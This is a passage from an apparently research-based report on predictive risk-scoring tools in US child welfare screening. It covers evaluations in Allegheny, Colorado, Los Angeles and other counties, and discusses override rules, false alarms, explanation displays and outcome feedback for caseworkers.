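Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, looked beyond Colorado and Pennsylvania, using data on just over a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states, which adopted tools between 2016 and 2019. In 116 of the counties, the tool was Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback. It flags a child whose predicted chance of another confirmed case of maltreatment within 12 months is above 50%. The caseworker then usually goes back over the evidence, and a supervisor reviews the file.

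Eiermann matched each investigation from the year after the tool's adoption to similar ones from the year before, in the same county and with a child of the same race, gender and history. Investigators confirmed maltreatment 0.8 percentage points less often afterwards. Since they confirm it in about a fifth of investigations, that is a relative fall of around 4%. The fall was 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 for Hispanic children, with no clear change for white children. Confirmations rose by 2.1 points for the tenth of children at highest risk, who were more likely to come from families on public assistance.

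There are several reasons to treat these figures with caution:

- The results by level of risk don't fit the overall result. Averaged over ten equal groups, they imply a rise of about 0.3 points, not a fall of 0.8. Eiermann matched cases separately within each group, which might account for some of the difference.
- He had no access to the tools' actual scores, so he built his own to sort children by risk.
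- When he left out the two months on either side of the adoption date, the fall for Black children disappeared, and confirmations for white children rose by a point.
- When he pretended that each county had adopted its tool a year earlier, confirmations for Hispanic children appeared to *rise* by 1.3 points. A false date should produce no effect, so the method can generate changes as large as the real ones.

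A fall in confirmations could mean that investigators wrongly accused fewer parents or that they missed more abuse. Later confirmations could help distinguish these explanations, but they rose by 1.3 points after both the real adoption date and the false one, so the tools probably did not cause the rise. Eiermann found no sign in any version of his analysis that the tools reduced repeat maltreatment, which was one of their main purposes. He also notes that more places had dropped such tools than adopted them since late 2018, and that agencies commonly cited limited long-term benefit as the reason.

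Research outside the United States has concentrated on the tools rather than their effects on decisions. CPH Tech Policy Brief, a University of Copenhagen publication, describes controversial Danish pilots of algorithms for identifying children at risk. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) audited one of these algorithms, Decision Support, for biases and other faults. An audit can show that a tool is unfit for use, but not whether staff would make better decisions with a good one. No trial outside the United States seems to have reported results.

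The table sets the American studies side by side.

| Study | Decision stage | Who decides | Main outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado county, randomised | Hotline screening | Team; use of the score is voluntary | Hospital visits | Less harm, with no more investigations |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues, Douglas County, randomised | Hotline screening | Team; score is advisory | Discussion time, investigations | Small changes; too few families to judge effects on children |
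| Baron and colleagues, Northampton County, randomised | Review of investigations | Supervisor | Placements, services, later referrals | More action at highest risk; fewer later referrals |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, Allegheny County, before and after | Hotline screening | Staff; supervisor can override high-score default | Accuracy, racial disparities | Smaller disparities; an early effect partly faded |
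| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny County, before and after | Hotline screening | Staff; supervisor can override high-score default | Racial gaps in screening and removal | Both gaps narrowed |
| Eiermann, 121 counties, before and after | During investigation | Caseworker and supervisor; a flag prompts review | Confirmed maltreatment | Fewer overall, more at highest risk; no drop in repeats |

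### Why a biased-looking score can narrow a racial gap

Racial gaps in Allegheny narrowed after staff got the score, yet decisions based on the score alone would have produced a wider gap than staff did. Both findings can be true because the first compares staff who have the score with staff who don't, while the second compares staff who have the score with the score alone.

The arithmetic is easier to see in an invented county where 60% of Black children and 40% of white children have high scores. The gap in investigation rates has two parts:

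gap = d + (0.60 − 0.40) × s

Here d is how much more often the county investigates a Black child than a white child with the same score, and s is how much more often it investigates high-scoring children than low-scoring ones.

| Who decides | d | s | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the score | 12 points | 10 points | 14 points |
| Staff with the score | 4 points | 16 points | about 7 points |
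| Score alone | 0 points | 100 points | 20 points |

Staff without the score treat similar children differently but pay little attention to risk. Decisions based on the score alone are identical for children with the same score, but they reflect the whole difference in scores between the two groups. The gap between the groups is smallest when staff have the score, because they treat similar children more equally without following the score very closely.

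Allegheny's results fit this pattern. The overall racial gap fell by 3.3 points, and the gap among referrals with the same score fell by 3.1, so nearly all of the improvement came from treating similar referrals more alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that racial gaps varied less from worker to worker once workers had the tool.

However, the racial gap in investigations can narrow because staff investigate more white children or because they investigate fewer Black children, and these changes affect families differently. In Allegheny, the gap narrowed mostly at high scores, where the default pushes staff to investigate everyone, so some of the change may have come from investigating more white children. In the Colorado trial, it narrowed at low scores, where teams investigated fewer Black children.

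The Colorado finding is much less secure because it rests on only 170 Black children. Across all scores, the gap in screening fell from about 20 points to 7, but that change is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among children with below-median scores, the gap fell to about 2 points with the tool, from either 60 (in the paper's text) or 43 (in its regression table). This drop is statistically significant, but the planned analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting children at the median, found no significant change.

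Differences in harm also appeared to shrink by half or more for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a software command. They had not planned to study differences by gender.

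Their simulation suggests that deciding by the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff did. The extra investigations would not have reduced harm to those children any more than staff did with the tool, so the trial provides little justification for them.

### Who did the evaluating

Two of the three researchers who wrote the main Allegheny study, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, helped build the tool. Vaithianathan's centre also built the tool she studied in the western county.

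Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had some connection to the project, although Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) does not credit them with writing the report on the original model. The county awarded Stanford the evaluation contract, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). A public and private partnership, which included the Richard King Mellon Foundation and Casey Family Programs, paid for both the tool's development and its evaluation. Two outside reviewers criticised drafts of the evaluation before the county published it.

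Grimon and Mills did not build the Colorado tool, and they describe themselves as independent of its developers. But the developers ran the random assignment and supplied the scores, and the trial is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The hospital records are a useful safeguard because they came from the state's hospital association, not from the agency or the developers. Registering the trial in advance was another safeguard, although the registered plan did not include the harm index.

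This evidence is also limited because all three randomised trials tested tools built by the Centre for Social Data Analytics, whose researchers also helped build Allegheny's. Using independent evaluators would not remove this limit. Eiermann mainly studied another organisation's tool and found the least encouraging results, though he also used a weaker method and looked at a different decision. An agency that buys a tool elsewhere or builds its own, as Nebraska plans to, would need to run its own trial to find out whether the tool helps.

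## Who should have the final say over a decision?

The tools in these studies came with different rules about decision authority, meaning who makes a decision, who can reverse it and what a reversal requires. A team in the Colorado trial could ignore a score without giving a reason, but an Allegheny supervisor who wanted to close a referral with a very high score had to explain why.

The table lists five possible arrangements, from loosest to strictest. The last column is a judgement about who should answer for a mistake, based on the principle that people should answer for what they had the information, time and power to change.

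| Role of the score | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the file should record | Who should answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional information | Worker or team | Supervisor, under the ordinary rules | The decision, the reasons and whether anyone opened the score | Worker or team |
| Recommendation | Worker or team, knowing what the tool advises | Supervisor, under the ordinary rules | The advice and whether staff followed it | Worker or team for the decision, agency for the advice |
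| Default | The agency's threshold, unless someone steps in | A named person, usually a supervisor | The score, the default and the reason for any override | Agency if the default stands, otherwise the person who overrode it |
| Compulsory second review | The first worker, subject to a reviewer | The reviewer | Both opinions and what changed | Each for what they could see |
| Automatic decision | The agency, when it writes the rule | Nobody, until someone complains or appeals | The rule, the inputs and the score | Agency |

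### Scores that staff may ignore

In the Colorado trial, managers encouraged teams to consult the score, but Grimon and Mills report that teams faced no professional repercussions for ignoring it. Similarly, the western county that had scores only in the morning told the supervisors who ran its meetings to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise to deliberate as before.

Staff can come to treat an optional score as a recommendation even if nobody decided that they should. The western county's colours may have had this effect, since investigations increased at the point where orange changed to red. Allegheny's first display sorted scores into low, medium and high. Cheng and colleagues suggest that staff read "high" as advice to screen in, "low" as advice to screen out and "medium" as no advice either way.

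Advice that a tool implies but doesn't state is awkward for staff, who answer for the decision while the agency can say it never told them what to do. An agency that wants to recommend something should probably say so in words. Staff would then have a definite claim to disagree with, and the agency would have to defend its choice of threshold.

### Allegheny's high-score rule

The tool that Allegheny County launched in August 2016 applied a "mandatory screen-in" flag to families with removal scores of 18 or more. Despite the flag's name, a supervisor could still screen a family out after documenting the reasons and having them reviewed.

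Supervisors already made the final decision on every referral, flagged or not; call screeners only made recommendations. The rule left that authority with supervisors but required them to justify in writing any decision not to investigate a flagged family. They did not have to justify sending an investigator.

Supervisors overrode the rule fairly often. Between August 2016 and May 2018, 29.3% of the children on referrals where staff had a choice met the condition for a flag, and supervisors screened out 21.0% of those children. The 21.0% figure is only a rough guide to overrides, because Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores, and the software fault had kept the flag off many of these referrals. Among referrals that did display the flag during the fault, staff screened out about a third.

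The county replaced the model in November 2018 and has since changed the rule. Its 2024 research brief no longer mentions mandatory screen-ins. Under the high-risk protocol, the default is now to investigate at scores of 18 to 20. Under the low-risk protocol, the default is not to investigate at scores of 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven. A supervisor can override either default.

A wrong high-risk default puts a family through an unnecessary investigation, but the investigator who visits can discover the mistake. If the low-risk default is wrong, nobody visits, and the agency may learn of the mistake only when someone calls again or the child is hurt. The age limit helps by keeping the youngest children out of the low-risk protocol. Regularly rechecking a few of the referrals that staff closed under the protocol would also help.

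A default can also move discretion to an earlier step. Allegheny's screeners decide which relatives to add to a referral, and adding a father with a long record can trigger the high-risk default. A screener who disagrees with the rule could avoid it by leaving him off the referral. No study has shown that screeners do this, but some have run the tool with and without a relative to see how the score changed. An agency that audits overrides should also check who is listed on the referral.

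### Second reviews in Los Angeles and New York

A score can also determine which families get a closer look, without setting a default outcome. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, by Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, describes a model the county has used in this way since August 2021, starting in three regional offices. The model runs overnight on open investigations and marks the riskiest 10% for "enhanced support", provided the investigation includes a child aged ten or younger. Supervisors see the label, but not the score, in a management report they already use. Other families get no label.

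The caseworker can see the label too. The county wanted the caseworker and supervisor to discuss it, as they already did with the results of their risk forms. The county suggested responses but required none. A supervisor might review the family's records with the caseworker before the first visit, bring in a community organisation, or consult a senior manager at the start of the investigation instead of at the end.

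The county placed the model between decision points so that no decision to investigate, open a case or remove a child depends on its label. California's social services department had advised against tying a model to any specific decision, but thought one might help in directing services and managing staff. The caseworker and supervisor therefore keep the authority they had before, and the model affects only how early and how closely a supervisor gets involved.

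Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* reports that the tool helped managers decide which cases to spend time on, and that child safety improved significantly in the pilot offices. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the county did not choose those offices at random and carried out the analysis with the research group that led the model's development. The county nevertheless made the tool permanent and announced that it would extend it to three more offices (Los Angeles County, 2024). A further use, Enhanced Referral Review, began in July 2025, and the county widened the review's selection criteria in April 2026 (Los Angeles County DCFS, *Report Addendum No.1*, 2026).

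New York City's child welfare agency also uses scores to select cases for extra review, but reportedly doesn't tell the caseworker that a score was the reason. This keeps the caseworker's own assessment independent of the score. But a caseworker who doesn't know about the score can't point out, for example, that it counts a father who left years ago. If the reviewer presses for stronger action, the caseworker also can't tell whether the reviewer is responding to facts in the file or to the score. The agency could compromise by revealing the score after the caseworker has recorded a first assessment.

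A compulsory review needs a trigger that the first worker can't easily avoid. Los Angeles had such a rule for its older risk forms, but Nash found a gap in it. If the form rated a family high-risk and the investigator's finding was "inconclusive", a senior manager had to review the referral before anyone closed it. If the finding was "unfounded", the policy required no such review, so the investigator's own finding determined whether a manager had to check the work. Nash recommended a rule on management approval for both findings.

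The county is still working on this. In June 2026 its board advanced a plan for the department to examine how it protects children up to age five, including levels of review, according to the Office of Supervisor Janice Hahn's *Supervisors Move to Bolster County's Protections for Vulnerable Children Under 5* (2026).

### When there are too many alarms

Reviews work only if the reviewer has time for them and expects some of them to matter. Los Angeles had learned this from an earlier project, AURA, which the software company SAS developed with the county to predict which children would suffer a tragic outcome. The pilot finished in October 2014. According to Nash's official report, the tool correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk but also gave high scores to 3,829 others who turned out to be false positives.

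There were 22 false alarms for each correct one, so only about 4% of the alarms were right. Nash warned that so many alarms could overwhelm the system. How serious this would be depends on what an alarm triggers. If each of the 4,000 alarms led to a two-hour file review, the reviews would take 8,000 hours, or about 47 hours for each child correctly identified. A large department might accept that. If each led to 30 hours of extra investigation, the total would be 120,000 hours, and thousands of families would face closer scrutiny for little reason.

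False alarms may do more harm by reducing reviewers' attention than by taking up their time. If 4% of alarms are correct and they arrive in random order, a reviewer has a better than 40% chance of checking 20 in a row without finding a correct one. Someone with that experience could easily start approving files after a glance. The review would then catch very little, even though a person still looked at every alarm.

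The problem comes largely from trying to predict something rare. In test data for the county's current model, 13.8% of investigated children entered foster care within two years. The model would have marked 40.8% of the children who entered foster care for enhanced support, along with about 5% of those who stayed at home. The table applies these two rates to foster care and to a hypothetical outcome that affects one child in 1,000.

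| Per 10,000 investigated children | Foster care | Invented rare outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the outcome | 1,380 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 563 | 4 |
| False alarms | 431 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 57% | Less than 1% |

The current model is right much more often than AURA partly because it predicts removal, which is far more common than the deaths and severe injuries AURA predicts. The comparison makes the current model look better than it is, since removal is the agency's own action and only a stand-in for harm. Some children counted as AURA's false alarms may also have needed help, even though they did not die or suffer a severe injury.

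Los Angeles dropped AURA, in part because the county could not see how the software weighted its inputs. Illinois also gave up a private company's tool after a brief trial. Cheng and colleagues attribute both decisions to the tools' high error rates and hidden workings. Hidden workings make errors harder to manage, because a reviewer who can't see what prompted an alarm has to search the whole file before dismissing it.

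An agency can limit the number of alarms by setting the threshold to match the time its reviewers have. If a supervisor oversees 30 new cases a week and has time to do three extra reviews properly, the threshold should flag about a tenth of cases. Los Angeles chose its 10% threshold partly because of supervisors' workload. Many children fall below that threshold, including nearly 60% of those who later entered foster care.

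### Decisions that no person makes

Some screening decisions are already automatic, but they depend on the allegation rather than a score. Pennsylvania law requires certain allegations of abuse to go straight to investigation, and the western county must formally investigate any allegation of sexual abuse. Legislators or state officials have decided every such case in advance, and a supervisor who disagrees cannot overrule them.

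A score could not simply take over this role at the hotline, because the Colorado tools can't determine whether the current allegation meets the legal test for an investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that their county's tool therefore has no legal criterion to act on. Giving the model the allegation would remove part of the obstacle, but someone would still have to judge whether a neighbour's vague account describes neglect as the law defines it.

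The law seems much less likely to stop an agency from giving a score heavy weight. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that current American legal standards probably allow this as long as the agency does not decide solely on the basis of the tool. They discuss the point only briefly and cite no court ruling on a child welfare score to support it. If they are right, the law requires a person in the process but places few limits on what that person does, so a supervisor who approves 50 defaults an hour might satisfy it. Whether families can challenge the result is a separate question.

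### The adherence dilemma

Choosing between these arrangements is hard for agencies because both extremes have drawbacks. Haim and Vaithianathan describe this as a dilemma for "street-level bureaucracies", meaning public services whose frontline staff have a lot of discretion. If a tool is optional, staff may come to ignore it, making it superfluous. If staff have to follow it, the agency loses the judgement that was its reason for keeping them in charge.

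They base the first half of the dilemma on their own county, where the score's modest effects faded even as supervisors opened it more often. But they measured those effects mainly by whether staff investigated fewer low-risk and more high-risk families. In the Colorado trial, access to an optional score did not increase investigations of high-scoring children either, yet children seem to have come to less harm. A tool may therefore be useful even when decisions do not follow its scores more closely, and an agency may be mistaken to make it compulsory because staff "ignore" it.

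Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a middle course in which the score sets a default that the team can override by giving written reasons. For example, a county could presume that every referral rated high or very high should be screened in. They expect the effort of explaining an override to make teams take the score more seriously while leaving people in charge. They also see less danger that the score would in effect make the decision, because groups discuss most referrals in their county.

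Their own figures suggest that this default would be too broad. After the tool's launch, about 35 of every 100 children referred to the screening teams had a high or very high rating. When the tool was not available, teams screened in about 48% of the high group and 34% of the very high group, the lowest share of any risk level. If the teams kept making the same decisions, they would have to write reasons for about 20 of every 100 children. If they always followed the default, the share of children screened in would rise from about 42% to about 62%.

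Neither result is attractive. Teams that have to justify one decision in five will probably start using stock phrases, and increasing investigations by half would be a major change of policy. Some of those screen-outs must be mistakes that a default would catch, but the score can't distinguish them from calls about families the agency has just investigated or is already helping, or from calls that don't allege abuse or neglect as the law defines them.

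Los Angeles's older risk forms had a similar default, and staff often departed from it. The manual recommended opening a case for services whenever a family was rated high or very high risk, unless staff gave a further explanation. Nash's office looked at referrals from 2012 to 2016 that ended in a critical incident, a near-fatality or a death. The numbers below are for children whose families were rated high or very high risk.

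| Investigator's finding | Agency opened a case | Agency did not |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation substantiated | 304 | 167 |
| Allegation not substantiated | 5 | 162 |

When the investigator had not substantiated the allegation, staff departed from the default for 97% of the children. They had a good reason, because the department had told them in a memo never to open a case for a child without a substantiated allegation. A default at the hotline could easily conflict with the legal test for an investigation in the same way. The sample includes only cases that ended badly, so it can't show how often staff were right to depart from the manual.

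Written reasons may not be good evidence of how staff reached a decision either. Several Los Angeles workers told Nash's office that staff often filled in the forms to document a decision they had already made. Staff could also pick a reason for an override after deciding on it, especially if a drop-down menu offers "family already receiving services" and the team still has other referrals to discuss.

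The best evidence for a default comes from Allegheny. Racial gaps in screening narrowed there after the tool was introduced, mostly at the high scores where the default applies, and supervisors kept overriding it. But the score and the default were introduced together, so the before-and-after studies don't show how much the default added. Grimon and Mills mention unfinished work by Lacey and colleagues on Allegheny's rule. Its results so far suggest that investigating a family can improve a child's health.

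In Colorado, teams with the tool were already finding many of the children at highest risk, so Grimon and Mills expect only modest gains from a compulsory rule. They also expect it to lead to more investigations. A default may be more useful where staff tend not to look at the score.

A narrower default could avoid some of these problems. The agency could apply it only to the very highest scores, exclude families with a recent investigation, and require a second review instead of presuming an investigation. If a team wanted to screen out a child with a score of 20, a supervisor from another team would spend five minutes on the history and either agree or send the referral back with a question. People would still make the judgement, and no family would be investigated by default. This approach is untested, and it would work only if such cases were rare enough for the second supervisor to take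 each one seriously.

### When discretion exists only on paper

Staff may be allowed to override a score and still be afraid to do so. Nash's report was prompted by the death in August 2016 of Yonatan, an 11-year-old boy allegedly killed by his mother. The county had investigated his family four times. Each time, the risk form rated the family as high risk, but the allegations turned out to be unfounded or inconclusive. Within a month of his death, the county board ordered a review of its risk tools. Nash concluded that the form appeared to have "got it right" in this case.

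That is true in a limited sense. The form predicted that someone would report the family again, not that the boy would die. In a California study of the form, 43% of high-risk families had another investigation within 18 months, and 9% had a child removed after one. An investigator who closed every high-risk case without further action would usually see no disaster, but after a death, it looks as if the investigator ignored a warning.

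Staff can see that overriding a high score exposes them to more blame than accepting it. If a supervisor overrides the score and the child dies, the file contains the score, the override and the supervisor's name. If the supervisor lets the default stand and a family is investigated needlessly, there will rarely be an inquiry. Haim and Vaithianathan note that agencies can be expected to investigate too much for the same reason. Requiring reasons only for screening out makes the imbalance worse, because it creates evidence against only one kind of mistake.

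A low score can give staff an excuse to do less. In Los Angeles, developers checked their model against 19 children who died by homicide between 2016 and 2020 after an earlier investigation. It would have flagged ten of them for enhanced support. A caseworker who took the lack of a flag as reassurance would have been wrong about the other nine.

Holding people to account can still improve decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people who had to answer for their decisions were less likely to follow a tool blindly. The effect probably depends on what they have to answer for. If an inquiry judges staff only on how the case ended, their safest course is to follow every high score. If it judges whether the decision was reasonable given what they knew at the time, they have more reason to think it through and record their reasoning. Allegheny's software fault shows why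 the agency has to answer for its share, since staff could not have known that a flag was missing from the screen.

Targets for override rates can also stop staff from using the discretion they formally have. Suppose investigation is the default for 100 families, 30 of whom do not need it. If managers expect an override rate of no more than 20%, even a team that judges every case correctly has to investigate ten families unnecessarily. A minimum target would be just as arbitrary. Monitoring can have a similar effect without any target. Some Allegheny staff followed high scores against their own judgement because they knew that analysts were tracking overrides.

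The rate at which staff override the tool is, on its own, weak evidence of whether they are exercising judgement. A low rate might mean that the tool is good, that staff are afraid to overrule it or that nobody is reading the files. A manager could learn more by reading a sample of decisions, including some where staff followed the tool, and checking whether the recorded reasons hold up. The agency can also use those reasons to improve the tool.

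Time pressure is a less obvious reason for teams to accept the default. Teams in the western county meet for an hour to discuss up to four referrals, which leaves about 15 minutes for each. If an override takes three minutes to write up, it uses a fifth of that time, whereas accepting the default requires no write-up and passes the work to an investigator in another team. Tired staff will tend to choose the quicker option. An agency could reduce this bias by asking for a sentence of explanation whichever way the team decides.

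### Teams and single supervisors

The number of people who share a decision may matter as much as the rule they work under. In Allegheny, one screener recommends and one supervisor decides. In the Colorado trial county, a team of about five had to decide unanimously, which gave every member a chance to object to a score or to a colleague who wanted to dismiss it.

Grimon and Mills compared larger and smaller teams, most of which had four to six members. The tool seemed to reduce harm somewhat more in larger teams, but the difference could have been due to chance. On some measures, the tool also narrowed gaps between groups of children more in larger teams. This evidence is tentative because the county did not assign team sizes at random, so larger teams may have met on quieter days or included more experienced staff.

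Giving the decision to a group may have some benefits. Grimon and Mills point to research on juries, in which larger groups reached better and fairer decisions, and their own observations suggest that colleagues encouraged one another to keep using the tool. But people in a group can also avoid personal responsibility, and a unanimous decision can mean that a doubtful member has given up. If the notes recorded who had doubts and why, a later reviewer could tell real agreement from fatigue. Larger groups also cost more, because each additional member adds 15 minutes of staff time per referral.

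Agencies also drop group decisions first when they are busy. About a quarter of calls to the western county's hotline never reach a team because they do not meet the state's criteria for team review, and a supervisor decides them after consulting a colleague. When a team runs out of time on a busy day, its lead supervisor decides the remaining referrals alone. The Colorado trial county had an overflow group for referrals that did not fit into the regular meetings, and staff there did not open the tool. Grimon and Mills excluded the 544 children in that group from their analysis.

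These arrangements are understandable, but they remove the safeguards on the days when staff are most likely to make mistakes. A single supervisor at the end of a long session has no colleague to question a high score or to notice a worrying detail in a referral with a low one. An agency that relies on group discussion to stop staff from giving the score too much weight needs a plan for such days. It could hold the least urgent referrals until the next morning, as the western county does when it is less busy, or have a second supervisor check any decision that one person made alone.

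## What feedback should pass between workers and the tool?

A supervisor who can overrule a score needs to know what it is based on, and the agency needs to know why she overruled it. Workers also need to find out what happened to the families. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that hotline staff in Allegheny had little or no opportunity to get feedback on decisions they made with the tool. They lacked contextual feedback, meaning information about a particular case that helps a worker interpret a score, learn from an outcome or report an error.

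### Explaining a score

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screening staff in Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a model of the Colorado type. One of the four researchers was Vaithianathan, whose centre built the model. The researchers first asked three teams to decide a batch of old referrals with the model's scores shown. Teams tended to ignore a score that went against their intuition. One team said it did not understand the score well enough to use it properly, and staff wanted to know why the model gave particular scores.

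The researchers then designed five displays. One listed the facts that had raised or lowered a child's score, with a bar showing the size of each effect. Another let staff change a fact and see how the score changed. The other three showed similar families from the past, ranked the facts that mattered most to the model in general, and described past children with the same score. Staff objected to the display of similar families because their practice discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another, so the researchers left it out of the test.

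Thirteen screeners tried the other four displays in 73 case reviews. They called the list of facts helpful in 92% of reviews, the description of past children in 21% and the display for experimenting in 16%, and they never chose the general ranking.

These ratings measure what screeners like, which may differ from what helps them. To protect privacy, the researchers paired real callers' accounts with synthetic records, so the facts on the list did not come from the family in the account. They also could not check whether the list led to better decisions. Screeners' reasons for trusting a score are not very reassuring either. In 13 of 41 answers, screeners trusted a score because it or its explanation matched what they already thought, much as teams in Douglas County accepted scores that suited them.

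### How a list of facts can mislead

The bars came from a method called SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to divide a prediction among the facts behind it. For a logistic regression, if the facts are treated as independent, the contribution of each one to the model's sum is:

contribution = b × (x − average x)

Here x is the child's value, b is its weight, and the average is over referred children. Suppose each earlier referral has a weight of 0.2 and the average referred child has three. The invented siblings whose teacher called the hotline have two, so their history contributes 0.2 × (2 − 3) = −0.2. The display would list two reports of neglect as a "protective factor". The arithmetic is right, because the siblings have a shorter history than the average referred child, but a social worker would normally take "protective" to mean something that keeps a child safe.

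Missing data can have the same effect. One participant could not understand why two parents' missing dates of birth were shown as protective. A blank is hard to interpret unless you know why it is there. At the Midwestern agency that Moon and colleagues studied, some risk assessments were missing because a parent had refused, was in hospital or was in jail, and others because the caseworker thought the family had few needs.

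Related facts cause a different problem. The Larimer model included a child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands, so one could have a long bar while the other had none. Zytek and colleagues merged such facts, replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements, and cut the default list from more than 400 facts to ten.

Some staff, however, wanted to know what they could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk. Better wording can't make the predictions answer that question, because the model is based only on which facts tend to go with removal. For example, families who receive a service may have higher scores, but cancelling the service will not make their children safer.

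An explanation can also make a wrong score more convincing. Kawakami and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations led people to rely too much on a tool, even when it made large errors they might otherwise have noticed.

### What Allegheny's staff wanted to see

Kawakami and colleagues presented ten design ideas, most of them as sketches, to 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors. Not every participant saw every idea. The table covers five of the ideas.

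| Idea | Workers who expected it to be at least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|
| Add or remove facts and see how the score changes | 8 of 8 |
| Point out facts the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 |
| Show what the model used beside what it could not use | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened to similar families | 6 of 9 |
| Show workers how their own past decisions turned out | 4 of 6 |

Workers wanted to open the record behind each fact. One screener said that a mother's fourth referral might be the fourth about the same incident, from neighbours who were "sick of her". A bar labelled "four referrals" would hide this. Another remembered a child with serious behavioural health diagnoses whose score was low because the child had been treated in another county and the tool had no record of it. Staff screened the child in. A note on the screen that the tool had no health records from other counties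 would have explained the low score.

Uncertainty was harder to convey. One sketch showed a bell curve over the 20-point scale, but some workers said they would just read the score at the peak, and one expected it to be more confusing. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual, with the reason, although one supervisor said anyone reading the referral could see that already. The curve may also distract from the main source of doubt. If 14 of every 100 children with a score of 15 later enter foster care, nobody knows which 14, even if the model estimates the percentage precisely.

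The study covered one office and did not test working versions of these ideas, so it can't show that any of them improves decisions. More recent trials by Grimon and Mills and by Baron and colleagues can't show this either, because they compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, rather than staff who had different explanations of the same score.

Based on this evidence, a screen for the two siblings might contain the following:

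| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Score 15. About 14 in 100 children with similar records entered foster care within two years. This does not measure danger today. |
| Mother's records | Two neglect referrals, one closed without a visit and one investigated without a clear finding |
| Father's records | Three referrals about an older child; that child's placement in foster care ten years ago |
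| Not used | Today's call; who lives in the home now |
| Missing | Any records from the state where the mother lived until five years ago |

Each record would open with one click. The team needs to know which records to check more than exactly how much each one contributed, so the screen would have no bars showing contributions. It would take less than a minute to read, but a county should test it against showing the number alone before adopting it.

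### A note beside the score

In the invented case, the school has told a team member that the father moved away two years ago and no longer sees the children. Another member notices that the date of birth on the foster care record is not the father's. The note-taker writes, "Father gone two years, no contact, per school. Placement record has wrong date of birth. Please check."

The team should take the father's absence into account as context. The software could also remove him and show a lower score. All eight Allegheny workers who considered a display of this kind liked it, partly because the rules required them to include dead relatives and others with no part in the child's life. But there are good reasons not to let a note change the score silently.

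Deleting a person who has left the home can correct the score too much. Suppose a father's three old referrals add 0.4 to the model's sum. In the data behind the model, a quarter of fathers with such a record lived with the child, and for them the record was worth 1.0. The rest had left, and for them it was worth 0.2. The weight of 0.4 is roughly the average across all these fathers. Knowing that this father has left justifies taking off 0.2, but deleting him takes off the full 0.4.

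A supervisor who sees the lower score and then reads the note may also count the father's absence twice. Once workers have edited some scores in their own ways, "14 in 100" no longer describes any group of children that the agency can count.

The note may also be wrong. Moon and colleagues point out that case notes present the writer's perspective, and the writer may depend on what others say. If a note that a man has left automatically lowers the score, a mother hiding a violent partner can lower it by saying he has gone.

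The Allegheny workers suggested a better arrangement. Two screeners wanted supervisors to see the original and adjusted scores together, and a supervisor wanted a box in which the worker had to explain the change. This would make the worker's judgement visible and let someone else question it. Kawakami and colleagues contrast these suggestions with earlier research on a different assessment tool, where caseworkers altered the inputs because they saw no other way to regain control of their decisions.

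For the siblings, the simplest course is to leave the score at 15, show the note beside it, and mark the foster care record as disputed. The team screens the referral in because the caller says two young children are alone at night without dinner, and neither problem with the father's records affects that reason.

### Finding out what happened

Ninety days later, the team receives a short report:

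> *The investigator visited on the second day. The mother works nights and had no childcare. She left dinner in the fridge, but the girl was afraid to use the stove. Evening childcare began in the third week. The finding was inconclusive, and the agency closed the case. Nobody has made a new referral.*

A report that said only "not removed" would have been accurate, but the team would have learned very little from it. The longer report shows that the teacher was right about the evenings, that the missing dinners had an unexpected explanation, and that the visit led to something useful. It can't show whether the children would have been all right without the visit.

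The 90-day limit comes from an Allegheny supervisor, who thought that later events had less and less to do with the screening decision. For example, a child might enter foster care a year later because a single mother had died. Other workers objected to treating removal as simply a success or a failure, because it is the harshest thing the agency does but may also be what a child in severe danger needs.

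Some staff did not want outcome reports. One supervisor said that once a case left the call centre, "I'm done with it." A screener kept a private list of cases to look up, but said the results did not affect later decisions because so much else could influence them. Both feared that managers would use the feedback to judge them, even though the researchers had asked them to imagine that nobody else would see it.

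Their fear is reasonable. An agency could keep these reports out of personnel files and give managers only office-wide totals, but it probably could not promise to withhold them from an inquiry into a child's death. It should at least avoid ranking staff. One screener liked the idea of a contest for the best worker, but if supervisors give the hardest referrals to experienced screeners, as some in Allegheny do, the best screeners could easily come last.

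Outcome reports can also mislead staff if they arrive only after a disaster. Suppose a hotline screens out 10,000 referrals a year and two of them end in a child's death. Everyone in the office will know the details of those two cases and hear almost nothing about the other 9,998. Staff may conclude that they should investigate far more families, although they can't tell from the two deaths alone whether those referrals looked any different from the rest when they were screened out.

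A random sample would give a more balanced picture. Each month, a team could review ten of its decisions from three months earlier, including some to screen out a call. Members would reread what they knew at the time and say what they would do now before learning the outcome, so that a tragedy would be harder to see as obvious in hindsight. The team would have little information about what happened to screened-out families, because the agency usually learns nothing more about them unless someone calls again.

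### Practising on old cases

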